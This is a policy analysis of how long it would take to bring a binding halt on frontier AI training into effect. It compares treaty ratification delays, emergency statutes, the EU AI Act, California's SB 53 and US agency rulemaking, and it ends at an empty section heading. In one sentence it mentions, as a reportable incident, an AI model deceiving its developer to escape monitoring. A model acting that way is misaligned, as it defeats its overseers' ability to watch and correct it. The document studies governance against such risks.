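The American and Chinese governments announced their channel for AI incidents at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Each government also confirmed that their dialogue on AI will continue, with the next exchange due by November. In the official wording quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments promise to communicate and exchange views, but neither accepts any limit on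 training. The channel could shorten the recognition delay R if one government used it to share evidence that the other lacked, but it would not by itself shorten the activation delay A.

China and the United States had already agreed to hold a dialogue on AI before the break-in. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) dates that agreement to Trump's visit to China in May. According to Fudan University, the two countries' presidents had earlier agreed on an AI dialogue in November 2023, and their officials first met in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments therefore took six months to get from the 2023 agreement to a first meeting, and 34 months to get from that agreement to a channel for incidents.

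Britain's plan is at an earlier stage. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a Manchester Compact covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). If leaders agreed on it only at the end of 2027, that would be 17 months after OpenAI's disclosure, and the compact would set out principles without creating a duty to halt.

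Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). This puts two slow steps one after the other, although Parliament could work on the bill while diplomats negotiated the compact.

### The warnings of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 21 July, 121 days later. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, 222 days after the letter. The order used existing emergency-production powers to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government and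 share their safety test results.

Biden's executive order shows that a president can create a binding duty in months without waiting for Congress, but also that the next president can easily remove it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A treaty obligation that takes effect only after a trigger might have to stay in place much longer than that, so a government that relied on an executive order could lack the power to act when the trigger came.

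None of these measures included the pause the letter had asked for. The nearest equivalent came 14 months after the letter, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. If-then commitments of this kind inspired the conditional treaty, but in this one each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them.

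### Binding law in Europe and California

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, before most of the warnings about frontier models. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, after 39 months, but its duties arrived in stages:

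| Provision | Date of application | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| Most rules for high-risk uses, original date | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| The same rules, latest date in the Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone them | 2 December 2027 | 79 |

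For a year, developers of general-purpose models had legal duties that the European Commission could not yet enforce with fines. The postponement that the Commission proposed in November 2025 also shows that a date written into law can still change. The Commission proposed it mainly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it proposed an even later date, August 2028.

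The EU AI Act would be of limited use in a halt because the Commission can require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market but has no express power to stop a training run.

California was faster, taking just under a year to bring SB 53 into effect. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

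SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Nearly 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 and SB 53 taking effect. SB 53 is also less demanding, as it lacks SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely. Its reporting duty begins late for a warning system, because a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. However, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt.

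### How far the record applies to an emergency

The table brings the four sequences together, in months from each starting point.

| Sequence | Starting point | Voluntary commitment | Binding text signed | First duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | open letter | 4 | 7 (executive order) | 10 |
| US, 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure | 2 | no statute after 4.5 | not certain |
| California | first bill (SB 1047) | – | 20 | 23 |
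| EU | Commission's proposal | – | 38 | 45 |

The rows are not fully comparable. The American sequences start with a warning, but the other two start with a bill or proposal, so they leave out the time it took to decide a law was needed. The 2026 sequence is also unfinished. Congress might pass a law in 2027, so four and a half months is a minimum.

The voluntary commitments came quickly partly because they required little of the companies. Hiring an auditor costs a frontier company almost nothing compared with stopping its main research programme. Amodei wants a slower pace, and in November he asked for legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, but even he considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The ten weeks it took to reach the accord are therefore a poor guide to how soon the same companies would agree to a halt.

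An emergency might also lead legislators to act faster than they have so far. No government has yet accepted a warning as proof that loss of control was imminent. In September Speaker Johnson promised only "steady hands at the wheel" and further deliberation, and most of the measures since then treat the incidents as failures of security and testing. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, thought the Senate should return to Washington before the election if AI caused a "catastrophic event", but could otherwise wait until afterward. A legislature that considered the threat that urgent could probably pass a law faster than any in the table.

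Burnham told the public that a tipping point could be near, then proposed to seek an agreement over the following year. His response is not encouraging about whether a government would feel the urgency it needs to act quickly.

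## How long does treaty ratification take?

If the trigger comes before an AI treaty is in force, the activation delay A includes the time left for negotiation, ratification and any waiting period the treaty requires.

Negotiation is the least predictable stage. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear test explosions, took about 32 months from the start of substantive talks in January 1994 to its adoption by the UN General Assembly. But the negotiating conference had set up a body on the subject in 1982, and disagreement over its mandate blocked progress for years, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *History of the Treaty*. Governments talked for nearly two decades about protecting biodiversity on the high seas before they adopted an agreement in June 2023, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026).

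The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took only about nine months to negotiate, from December 1986 to September 1987, partly because governments had already adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985, after several years of talks. Some researchers recommend the same approach for AI, with a framework convention first and a protocol later. The ozone case suggests this can make the last negotiation short, provided governments finish the framework before they need the protocol.

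### Seven treaties

The table shows how long seven treaties took to enter into force after negotiations had finished. The last column starts from the day each treaty opened for signature, so it includes both ratification and any waiting period.

| Treaty | Text adopted | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Months from opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 12 June 1968 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 20 |
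| Biological Weapons Convention | 16 December 1971 | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | 35.5 |
| Montreal Protocol | 16 September 1987 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 15.5 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 3 September 1992 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 51.5 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 10 September 1996 | 24 September 1996 | not in force | more than 362 |
| Paris Agreement | 12 December 2015 | 22 April 2016 | 4 November 2016 | 6.5 |
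| High-seas biodiversity agreement | 19 June 2023 | 20 September 2023 | 17 January 2026 | 28 |

The dates for the Non-Proliferation Treaty come from the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, and those for the Biological Weapons Convention come from UNODA. The date of the Montreal text comes from the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1989).

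The six treaties in force took an average of 26 months to enter into force. That average understates how long ratification takes because it excludes the test-ban treaty, which has still not entered into force. Including the test-ban treaty at its present age raises the average to 74 months, and the average will keep rising until the treaty takes effect. The median of all seven is 28 months, and it would be the same whether the test-ban treaty took 5 years or 50. Seven treaties are too few to predict how long an eighth would take, and the six in force range from 6.5 months to more than four years.

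States also take very different amounts of time to ratify the same treaty. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* lists when each state signed and ratified. Among states that signed on the first day, Sweden ratified after 5 months, Germany after 19, Japan after 32 and Britain after 40. The United States and China both took 51 months, and Russia took nearly 58. Israel also signed that day but has never ratified.

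Governments probably spent much of this delay arguing or dealing with other priorities. Seventeen states, including the United States and China, ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in the three weeks before it took effect, although they had been able to do so for more than four years. Similarly, 18 states ratified the high-seas agreement on 9 June 2025, the day a UN ocean conference opened in Nice, according to the United Nations. A deadline or a summit can therefore bring ratifications forward, and the drafters of an AI treaty could plan one for this purpose.

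### Thousands of investment treaties

Larger samples better show how much ratification times vary. *Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) covers 2,595 bilateral investment treaties, which protect companies from one country when they invest in another. Countries signed them between 1959 and 2007, and 176 states were parties to at least one. The treaties are very similar, so differences in timing come mostly from the countries rather than the texts.

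About half of these treaties entered into force within two years of signature. Waits ranged from less than a month to 568 months, the longest being for a treaty that France and Chad signed in 1960 and that was still not in force in 2007. Of the treaties that entered into force, more than 90% did so within five years, but about a fifth of the sample, 565 treaties, had not entered into force when the data ended.

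Haftel and Thompson used event-history analysis to include those 565 treaties. The method estimates the chance that a wait will end in the next month, given how long it has already lasted. It counts a treaty signed in 1997 and still not in force in 2007 as having taken at least ten years, instead of dropping it or treating it as finished.

They found several things that make ratification slower or faster:

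- Countries whose leaders need no approval from the legislature are predicted to bring almost all their treaties into force within five years. When one country needs a majority in both houses, the figure falls to about half. The United States is in the hardest category, because it needs a supermajority.
- When many domestic bodies can block a policy, about 25% of treaties are predicted to be in force after five years, compared with about 50% when few can.
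- Pairs of countries that vote most alike in the UN General Assembly are predicted to ratify within 20 months. Pairs that vote less alike than average take about 40 months to reach the same rate.

All three results suggest that a treaty between the United States and China would be slow to ratify. The investment treaties were probably easier to ratify than an AI treaty would be, because most attracted little public attention and none required a country to stop its leading companies' main research. Haftel and Thompson expect treaties that demand more change to meet more resistance.

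One of their examples also shows that one country can delay a bilateral treaty. The United States and Russia signed an investment treaty in 1992. The US Senate approved it quickly, but competing economic interests blocked it in the Russian parliament, and almost twenty years later Russia had still not ratified it.

### Treaties in the US Senate

The Senate's formal steps take little time. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), one day must pass between the end of work on a treaty's text and the start of debate on the resolution of ratification, and senators often waive this requirement. The long delays come from senators deciding whether to spend time on the treaty, and from finding 67 votes.

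Judith Kelley and Jon Pevehouse measured US ratification delays in *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior*. They collected 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed since 1945 and were still awaiting approval at some point after 1967. Presidents sent 320 of them to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years. The United States ultimately ratified 268, and the average ratification time was two years. The two averages add up to a little under four years, though they cover slightly different groups of treaties.

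Waiting times vary widely, with standard deviations of about 4 years for the first step and 4.5 for the second, more than twice the averages. That happens when most treaties move fairly quickly and a few wait for decades. The longest waits were 43 years with a president and 41 years for ratification. The typical treaty was probably faster than the average suggests, but Kelley and Pevehouse report no medians. The averages also seem to leave out the 84 treaties that the United States never ratified, nearly a quarter of the total. In Kelley and Pevehouse's statistical model, a treaty's chance of moving forward in any given year falls slightly the longer it has waited.

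Kelley and Pevehouse attribute much of the delay to competing demands on the Senate's time. A president with strong support in Congress would rather use that time to pass domestic laws, which delays treaties. When the president's party held more seats than usual, the predicted delay before a treaty reached the Senate rose by about a year. Republican presidents took about two years longer than Democratic ones. Treaties that needed implementing legislation, as an AI halt probably would, were slower to win approval.

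The theory also suggests that ratification could be faster if senators believed that loss of control was close, because few other bills would compete with the treaty for their time. But having fewer competing bills would not remove opposition to the treaty itself. The Law of the Sea Convention, which reached the Senate in 1994, had the support of three presidents and more than two-thirds of senators but still did not get a vote, partly because a determined minority could use up so much of the Senate's time.

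Most modern presidents usually avoid Senate ratification by making executive agreements instead of treaties. According to Roll Call, the political scientist Jeffrey Peake found that the George W. Bush and Obama administrations made 95% of their international agreements this way. Peake also found that most of the treaties they did send to the Senate stalled without a vote in committee or on the floor.

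### How the rules for entry into force set the delay

A treaty's drafters decide how many ratifications it needs, from whom, and how long after the last required ratification it takes effect. These rules differ widely among the seven treaties.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Last one arrived | Wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | US, Britain, Soviet Union and 40 others | 5 March 1970 | none |
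| Biological Weapons Convention | 22, including the same three | 26 March 1975 | none |
| Montreal Protocol | 11, covering two-thirds of world use of the chemicals | before the end of 1988 | until 1 January 1989 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | any 65 | 31 October 1996 | 180 days |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | 9 still missing | 180 days |
| Paris Agreement | 55, covering 55% of emissions | 5 October 2016 | 30 days |
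| High-seas biodiversity agreement | any 60 | 19 September 2025 | 120 days |

Slow states hardly delay a treaty that needs only a set number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65, so its start date depended on the 65th state to ratify, Hungary. If a treaty instead names the states that must ratify, it can't take effect until the slowest of them does. Had the convention required the United States and China by name, it would have taken effect on 22 October 1997, about six months later than it did. Adding Russia would have moved the date to May 1998. If Israel had also been required, the convention would still not be in force.

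Even these dates may be too early. In April 1997 the convention was about to take effect with or without the United States and China, which gave both a reason to join in time. A rule requiring both countries to ratify before the convention could take effect would have removed that pressure.

A little probability shows how quickly a long list becomes a problem. If each named state has the same chance p of ratifying by some date, and they decide independently, the chance that all n of them have ratified is

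pⁿ

If each required state independently has a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them ratify is 90% for two states but only 10% for 44. When a treaty instead needs a set number of ratifications from any states, having more eligible states makes it more likely to reach that number. If each of 190 states has a 50% chance of ratifying, at least 60 are practically certain to do so. In practice, states do not decide independently, because they watch what their rivals do.

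The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, because its drafters wanted every state with nuclear weapons or significant nuclear technology to join. According to UNODA, India's negotiators objected that the clause was unprecedented and contrary to customary international law. India, Pakistan and North Korea have still not signed. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). That raised the number of missing ratifications from eight to nine.

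By the summer of 2026 the treaty had 179 parties, almost three times as many as the Chemical Weapons Convention needed to enter into force. Under that convention's rule, the treaty would probably have taken effect in the early 2000s and bound most of the world, but not the United States or China. An AI treaty that required only a set number of ratifications could have the same result. Sixty states without frontier developers could bring it into force while training continued in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. In mid-2025, when the high-seas agreement had 51 of the 60 ratifications it needed, neither country had ratified it.

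A treaty that is not in force can still have some effect. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades. Signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also set up a commission in November 1996 to build its monitoring system before all the required ratifications were in. This suggests that work on inspections under an AI treaty could also start early. The precedent is weaker for the halt itself, because countries that had already tested their weapons gave up relatively little by stopping, and in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

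Some treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement, take effect only after ratification by countries that account for a set share of the activity being regulated. An AI treaty could use shares of the world's computing power for AI. If the United States had 70% of it, China 15% and everyone else 15%, the United States alone could meet a two-thirds threshold, leaving China unbound. A 90% threshold would require both countries to ratify, even if the text named neither. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar rule based on industrialised countries' emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not reach its threshold without Russia, and it took effect only in February 2005, almost seven years after it opened for signature.

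Waiting periods are easier to shorten. States use them to set up a treaty's organisation and prepare their own laws, but the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the 1972 biological weapons treaty had none. The test-ban treaty has a 180-day wait that would start only after the 44th required ratification (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). In the fastest takeoff scenarios, a wait that long in an AI treaty could use up all the warning time, unless states agreed to apply the treaty provisionally.

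### When both the United States and China must ratify

A treaty that required ratification by only these two countries would avoid most of the test-ban treaty's problem, but it still could not take effect until the slower one ratified. The table shows how long that would have taken for each of the seven treaties.

| Treaty | US joined | China joined | Months from opening until both had joined |
|---|---|---|---|
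| Non-Proliferation Treaty | March 1970 | March 1992 | 284 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | March 1975 | November 1984 | 151 |
| Montreal Protocol | April 1988 | June 1991 | 45 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1997 | April 1997 | 51 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | no | no | more than 362 |
| Paris Agreement | September 2016 | September 2016 | 4 |
| High-seas biodiversity agreement | not by mid-2025 | not by mid-2025 | more than 20 |

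The top two rows tell us little about an AI treaty, because the government in Beijing did not hold China's UN seat when those texts were negotiated. The other five range from four months to never. Both times the two countries joined in the same month, they joined on the same day. The United States and the Soviet Union also deposited their ratifications of the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the same day in March 1970, about a year after the Senate approved it. Rivals may want to avoid being bound first, so a country that finishes its domestic procedures early may still wait for the other.

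The Paris Agreement took effect quickly partly because President Obama joined it as an executive agreement, without asking the Senate. Each country chose its own emissions target, which made it easier to argue that no Senate vote was necessary. An agreement that required the United States to stop private companies from training AI would be much harder to join without a Senate vote. Joining by executive agreement was also easy to reverse. President Trump has since withdrawn the United States twice, although presidents have also withdrawn from treaties that the Senate had approved.

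Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow may be a closer precedent, because two rivals had to limit something both considered vital. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences took effect 130 days after it was signed. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles took 176 days. New START, signed in April 2010, took ten months, and Haftel and Thompson mention that Republicans in Congress held it up for reasons that had little to do with national security. START II, signed in January 1993, never entered into force. Two willing governments can therefore bring a treaty into force in under a year, but either may become unwilling after signing.

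If both leaders wanted an AI treaty, the United States would probably take longer to ratify it than China. The Chinese legislature's standing committee, which approves important treaties, meets roughly every two months and seldom resists the leadership. In the US Senate, 34 votes can block a treaty, so it would need substantial support from both parties. If either leader did not want the treaty, the other country's speed would make no difference.

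### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One binding treaty on AI has already been drafted and signed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, finished its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024 after about two years of negotiation. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It requires parties to ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence or require parties to halt training, and China has not signed it.

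The convention needs only five ratifications, including three from members of the Council, one of the lowest thresholds of any treaty discussed here. It takes effect after a further wait of at least three months. In September 2025, a year after it opened, it still had fewer than five ratifications. Even if the rest had arrived that month, the wait would have kept it from taking effect before 1 January 2026, almost 16 months after it opened. The Paris Agreement needed eleven times as many ratifications and took less than half as long, so a low threshold does not make a treaty quick if governments see no reason to hurry.

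### The fastest cases

The quickest comparable treaty is probably the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. It was signed on 5 August and entered into force 66 days later, on 10 October, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water*. Only its three original parties had to ratify it, the Centre for International Law notes, and all three wanted it. Single countries have ratified other treaties about as fast or faster. The Senate approved the 2003 protocols admitting new members to NATO about two months after the United States signed them, and Fiji ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in six days. About two months is therefore a reasonable lower bound for ratification by two or three major powers, once they have a text. An AI treaty might take much longer. The 1963 treaty followed years of talks about a wider ban,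 and it let all three countries continue testing underground, so none of them had to give up its weapons programme. It required no inspectors on foreign soil and restricted only governments' activities, not those of private companies. The NATO protocols closely resembled earlier ones that senators already knew. A halt on frontier training would require two rivals to stop work that both consider essential, and each would want to know how it could check on the other before ratifying.

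## How long do the laws and agency rules that carry out a treaty take?

Even after ratifying a treaty, the US government would very probably need a statute before it could order AI companies to stop training. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered officials to take over American steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute gave him that power, so the companies sued, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court similarly ruled that the president cannot turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law by issuing an order; only Congress can do that. An AI company that received a halt order with no statute behind it would have a good case, and could keep training if a judge suspended the order while the case was heard. Britain is stricter, since no treaty changes domestic law there until Parliament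 passes an Act.

The statute usually leaves technical details, such as the compute threshold, to an agency. Congress can save a step by writing them into the statute, but they are then much harder to change, and a compute threshold may soon need changing.

### Ordinary statutes

The table lists three American and two British statutes that gave officials new powers over companies or gave companies new duties. The count for each statute begins when a legislator or minister first introduced a version of the bill.

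| Statute | Introduced | Signed | Months to pass | Main duty or power available | Further months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Sarbanes–Oxley Act (company accounts) | 14 February 2002 | 30 July 2002 | 5.5 | 29 August 2002 | 1 |
| US, Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act | 8 November 2017 | 13 August 2018 | 9 | 13 February 2020 | 18 |
| US, Take It Down Act (intimate images, including AI fakes) | 18 June 2024 | 19 May 2025 | 11 | 19 May 2026 | 12 |
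| UK, National Security and Investment Act | 11 November 2020 | 29 April 2021 | 5.5 | 4 January 2022 | 8 |
| UK, Online Safety Act | 17 March 2022 | 26 October 2023 | 19 | 17 March 2025 | 17 |

These five examples are not a random sample, and they make legislation look quicker than it is. All five passed, whereas only about 2% of the bills introduced in recent Congresses became law. The count also leaves out the time before a bill was introduced. The British government published its plan for online safety in April 2019, almost three years before it introduced the bill. Britain changed prime minister twice while Parliament was considering it.

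The quickest entry in the last column is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requiring executives to certify their companies' accounts. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act gave the SEC 30 days to issue the rule, and the SEC met the deadline partly because it had already proposed a similar one in June, before the Act passed.

Congress can also move fast against a single product. A bill to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market became law on 24 April 2024, 50 days after its introduction. Trump had tried to do much the same by executive order in 2020, but judges blocked him because the statute he relied on did not clearly allow it. The Supreme Court upheld the new law in January 2025, but Trump then repeatedly told officials not to enforce it while he negotiated a sale. A statute to carry out a halt would also depend on a president willing to enforce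 it, even if it passed quickly and survived in court.

### Statutes passed in days

In an emergency, legislatures have been much faster than this.

| Statute | Event | Government's first text | In law | Days from event | Days from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | attacks of 11 September 2001 | 19 September | 26 October 2001 | 45 | 37 |
| US, Emergency Economic Stabilization Act | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | 20 September | 3 October 2008 | 18 | 13 |
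| UK, Coronavirus Act | first confirmed British cases, 31 January 2020 | 19 March | 25 March 2020 | 54 | 6 |
| UK, Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act | British Steel's closure plan, 27 March 2025 | 12 April | 12 April 2025 | 16 | 0 |

Officials in each of the first three cases had earlier work to draw on. The PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance and investigative powers, mostly amended existing statutes, and the Justice Department had asked Congress for several of the same changes in the 1990s. In April 2008, Treasury staff had written a memo, "Break the Glass", on how to rescue the banks if the financial crisis got worse. British officials based the Coronavirus Act, which runs to more than 300 pages, partly on a draft bill for an influenza pandemic.

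Ministers imposed England's first lockdown under a public health statute of 1984 rather than the new Act. Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the lockdown on 23 March 2020, and three days later ministers made regulations closing shops and restaurants. The 1984 statute let them act first and seek Parliament's approval afterwards. The lockdown is one of the better precedents for a halt, since officials ordered thousands of private businesses to stop at once. The legal part took three days because the power already existed.

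The steel Act resembles a halt in a different way, because it gave ministers the power to direct what a private company did with its blast furnaces. Parliament met on a Saturday to pass it. But the Act was meant to keep the furnaces running, which the workers and most politicians wanted. A bill to stop the country's most valuable companies from doing their main research would have stronger opponents.

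Legislators may vote down a bill even in an obvious emergency. The House of Representatives rejected the 2008 bank rescue on 29 September, and stock prices fell so sharply that day that many members changed their minds before the second vote. A warning about AI might come from a testing institute's report instead of a public disaster, and legislators would then have to feel the urgency before anything had visibly gone wrong.

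Speed also affects how long legislators are willing to grant powers for. Congress set 16 of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, and most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers lasted two years. A halt might have to last longer than that, and a legislature that had passed the law in a hurry would then have to vote on it again.

### How an American agency makes a rule

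After Congress passes a statute, an agency normally makes rules through "notice and comment", which the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the process in GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). With the deadlines that other laws and orders add, it runs as follows:

1. **Drafting.** Managers approve a concept. Lawyers, economists and technical staff then write the rule and a preamble that gives the reasons for it, and estimate its costs, its paperwork and its effects on small businesses. No general time limit applies.
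2. **White House review.** The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant rules, including any likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. It generally has 90 days.
3. **Proposal.** The agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
4. **Comments.** Anyone may respond, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency must consider what they write and answer the significant points.
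5. **Final rule.** The agency revises the text and, if the rule is significant, sends it to OIRA for up to another 90 days before publishing it.
6. **Delayed effective date.** The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is a major one.
7. **Litigation.** Opponents can ask a court to suspend the rule or strike it down.

If OIRA uses all the time allowed for both of its reviews and the agency allows 60 days for comments, a major rule spends 300 days in these fixed periods. The reviews can change a rule substantially. OIRA reviewed 12 of the rules in GAO's sample, and 10 of them changed as a result.

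A court can strike down a rule after an agency has finished writing it. The Federal Trade Commission proposed a ban on most clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor in January 2023, and issued the final rule in April 2024. A Texas judge struck it down that August, nearly 20 months after the proposal and 15 days before the rule was due to take effect, ruling that the commission had no power to make it. An agency that halted AI training under a vaguely worded statute could lose in the same way, and AI companies would have the money and motive to sue immediately.

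### How long rules take

GAO found that agencies kept little systematic data on how long their rules took, so it randomly chose 16 major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies had completed between January 2006 and May 2008. The averages below, in years, come from the times GAO lists for each rule.

| Agency (4 rules each) | From start to proposal | From proposal to final rule | Total |
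|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Department of Transportation | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| All 16 rules | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

GAO reports an average of just over four years, which these figures confirm. Two of the totals in its chart are misprints. The stages of a rule on crash recorders in cars add up to 3.84 years, but the chart lists 2.84, and those of a rule on drug labels add up to 13.91, but the chart lists 5.91. The printed totals average only 3.7 years. The median is 3.4 years, below the correct average because a few rules took very long. The fastest rule took eight months and the slowest nearly 14 years.

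About 60% of the time passed before the agency published anything. Public comment falls in the remaining 40%, and the 300 days of fixed periods would make up only about a fifth of the average. The rest went on writing, analysis, internal approval and waiting while staff worked on something else. If an agency already had a proposal ready to publish, the median time left in GAO's sample would be about one year, which is still long for a halt but much shorter than 3.4 years.

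The agencies estimated their own starting dates, and some staff had worked on the same issues for years before those dates. GAO also warns that the sample does not represent all agencies or all rules. Size and complexity did not explain most of the differences in how long rules took, since some minor rules took about as long as major ones. Officials told GAO that a rule's priority affected its timing, and that rules with a statutory or court deadline might move faster. A rule needed for an AI halt would presumably get priority after a trigger, but staff could easily put it aside until then.

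Rules on workplace safety have taken even longer. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the 58 significant standards the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. Experts and officials blamed growing procedural requirements, the strict test that courts apply when companies challenge OSHA's evidence, and changing priorities, since work on several standards slowed when OSHA concentrated on another. An agency that had to prove in court that a type of AI training was dangerous might face similar delays, because the evidence about loss of control is much less settled than the evidence about most workplace hazards.

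More recent figures are somewhat lower. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that rules with a large economic effect took about 2.5 years on average, and almost 4 years at the EPA. Public Citizen counted from the date an agency first listed the rule in its published agenda, which can be after work began, so the lower average does not show that agencies became faster than when GAO measured them. Rules took more than four years on average when the agency asked the public for ideas before drafting a proposal. Agencies may do this mainly for difficult rules, so the extra step may not be what slowed them down.

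One attempt to write rules for frontier AI fits this pattern. After Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs, the Commerce Department began work on a rule to make the reports quarterly. It published a proposal in September 2024, more than ten months after the order, and had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A rule requiring companies to stop would need many more definitions, exceptions and appeal procedures than this one, which would only have required them to provide information.

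### Rules without prior comment

Agencies can sometimes issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before they ask for comments. They have three main legal ways to do this.

- The agency shows "good cause", meaning that prior notice would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.
- The rule concerns a military or foreign affairs function of the United States, to which the notice-and-comment requirements do not apply.
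- Another statute requires or allows the agency to skip the proposal.

Agencies often issue rules without first publishing a proposal. GAO found that they did so for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules between 2003 and 2010, though many of these were routine. For 84 of the 123 such major rules that GAO analysed, agencies cited a statute that authorised them to skip the proposal, prescribed the rule's content, or set a deadline too short for a proposal. Agencies often invited comments on the major rules after issuing them, but did not always respond.

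A halt rule might qualify under any of the three exceptions. Because it would carry out a treaty, the agency could call it a foreign affairs function, but courts have often wanted evidence that prior notice would harm relations with other countries. The good cause exception depends on how urgent a judge considers the danger. In 2004 a federal appeals court accepted that the threat of further terrorist attacks justified an immediate rule on revoking pilots' licences. In 2012 the same court threw out a rule for which the EPA had skipped notice mainly to help one truck-engine manufacturer. Courts have also rejected claims of urgency when the agency caused the urgency by waiting. A government that had ratified an AI treaty years earlier and never written its rules could face that objection, although a judge might well hesitate to let training restart during a declared emergency.

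The third option is the safest because it leaves the least for a court to decide. Congress could state in the implementing legislation that the first rules can be issued without a prior proposal. The draft SAFE AI Act would give almost immediate power to issue emergency halting orders, so the most urgent cases would not need a rule.

OSHA can also bypass its usual process for urgent hazards by issuing an emergency temporary standard, according to GAO. In September 2021 President Biden announced that large employers would have to require their workers to get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take regular tests. OSHA published the emergency standard 57 days later, on 5 November, which was about 50 times as fast as its average standard. The Supreme Court blocked it on 13 January 2022 because the majority thought OSHA's statute gave it power over workplace dangers but not over public health in general.

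### The chip-access rule of November 2026

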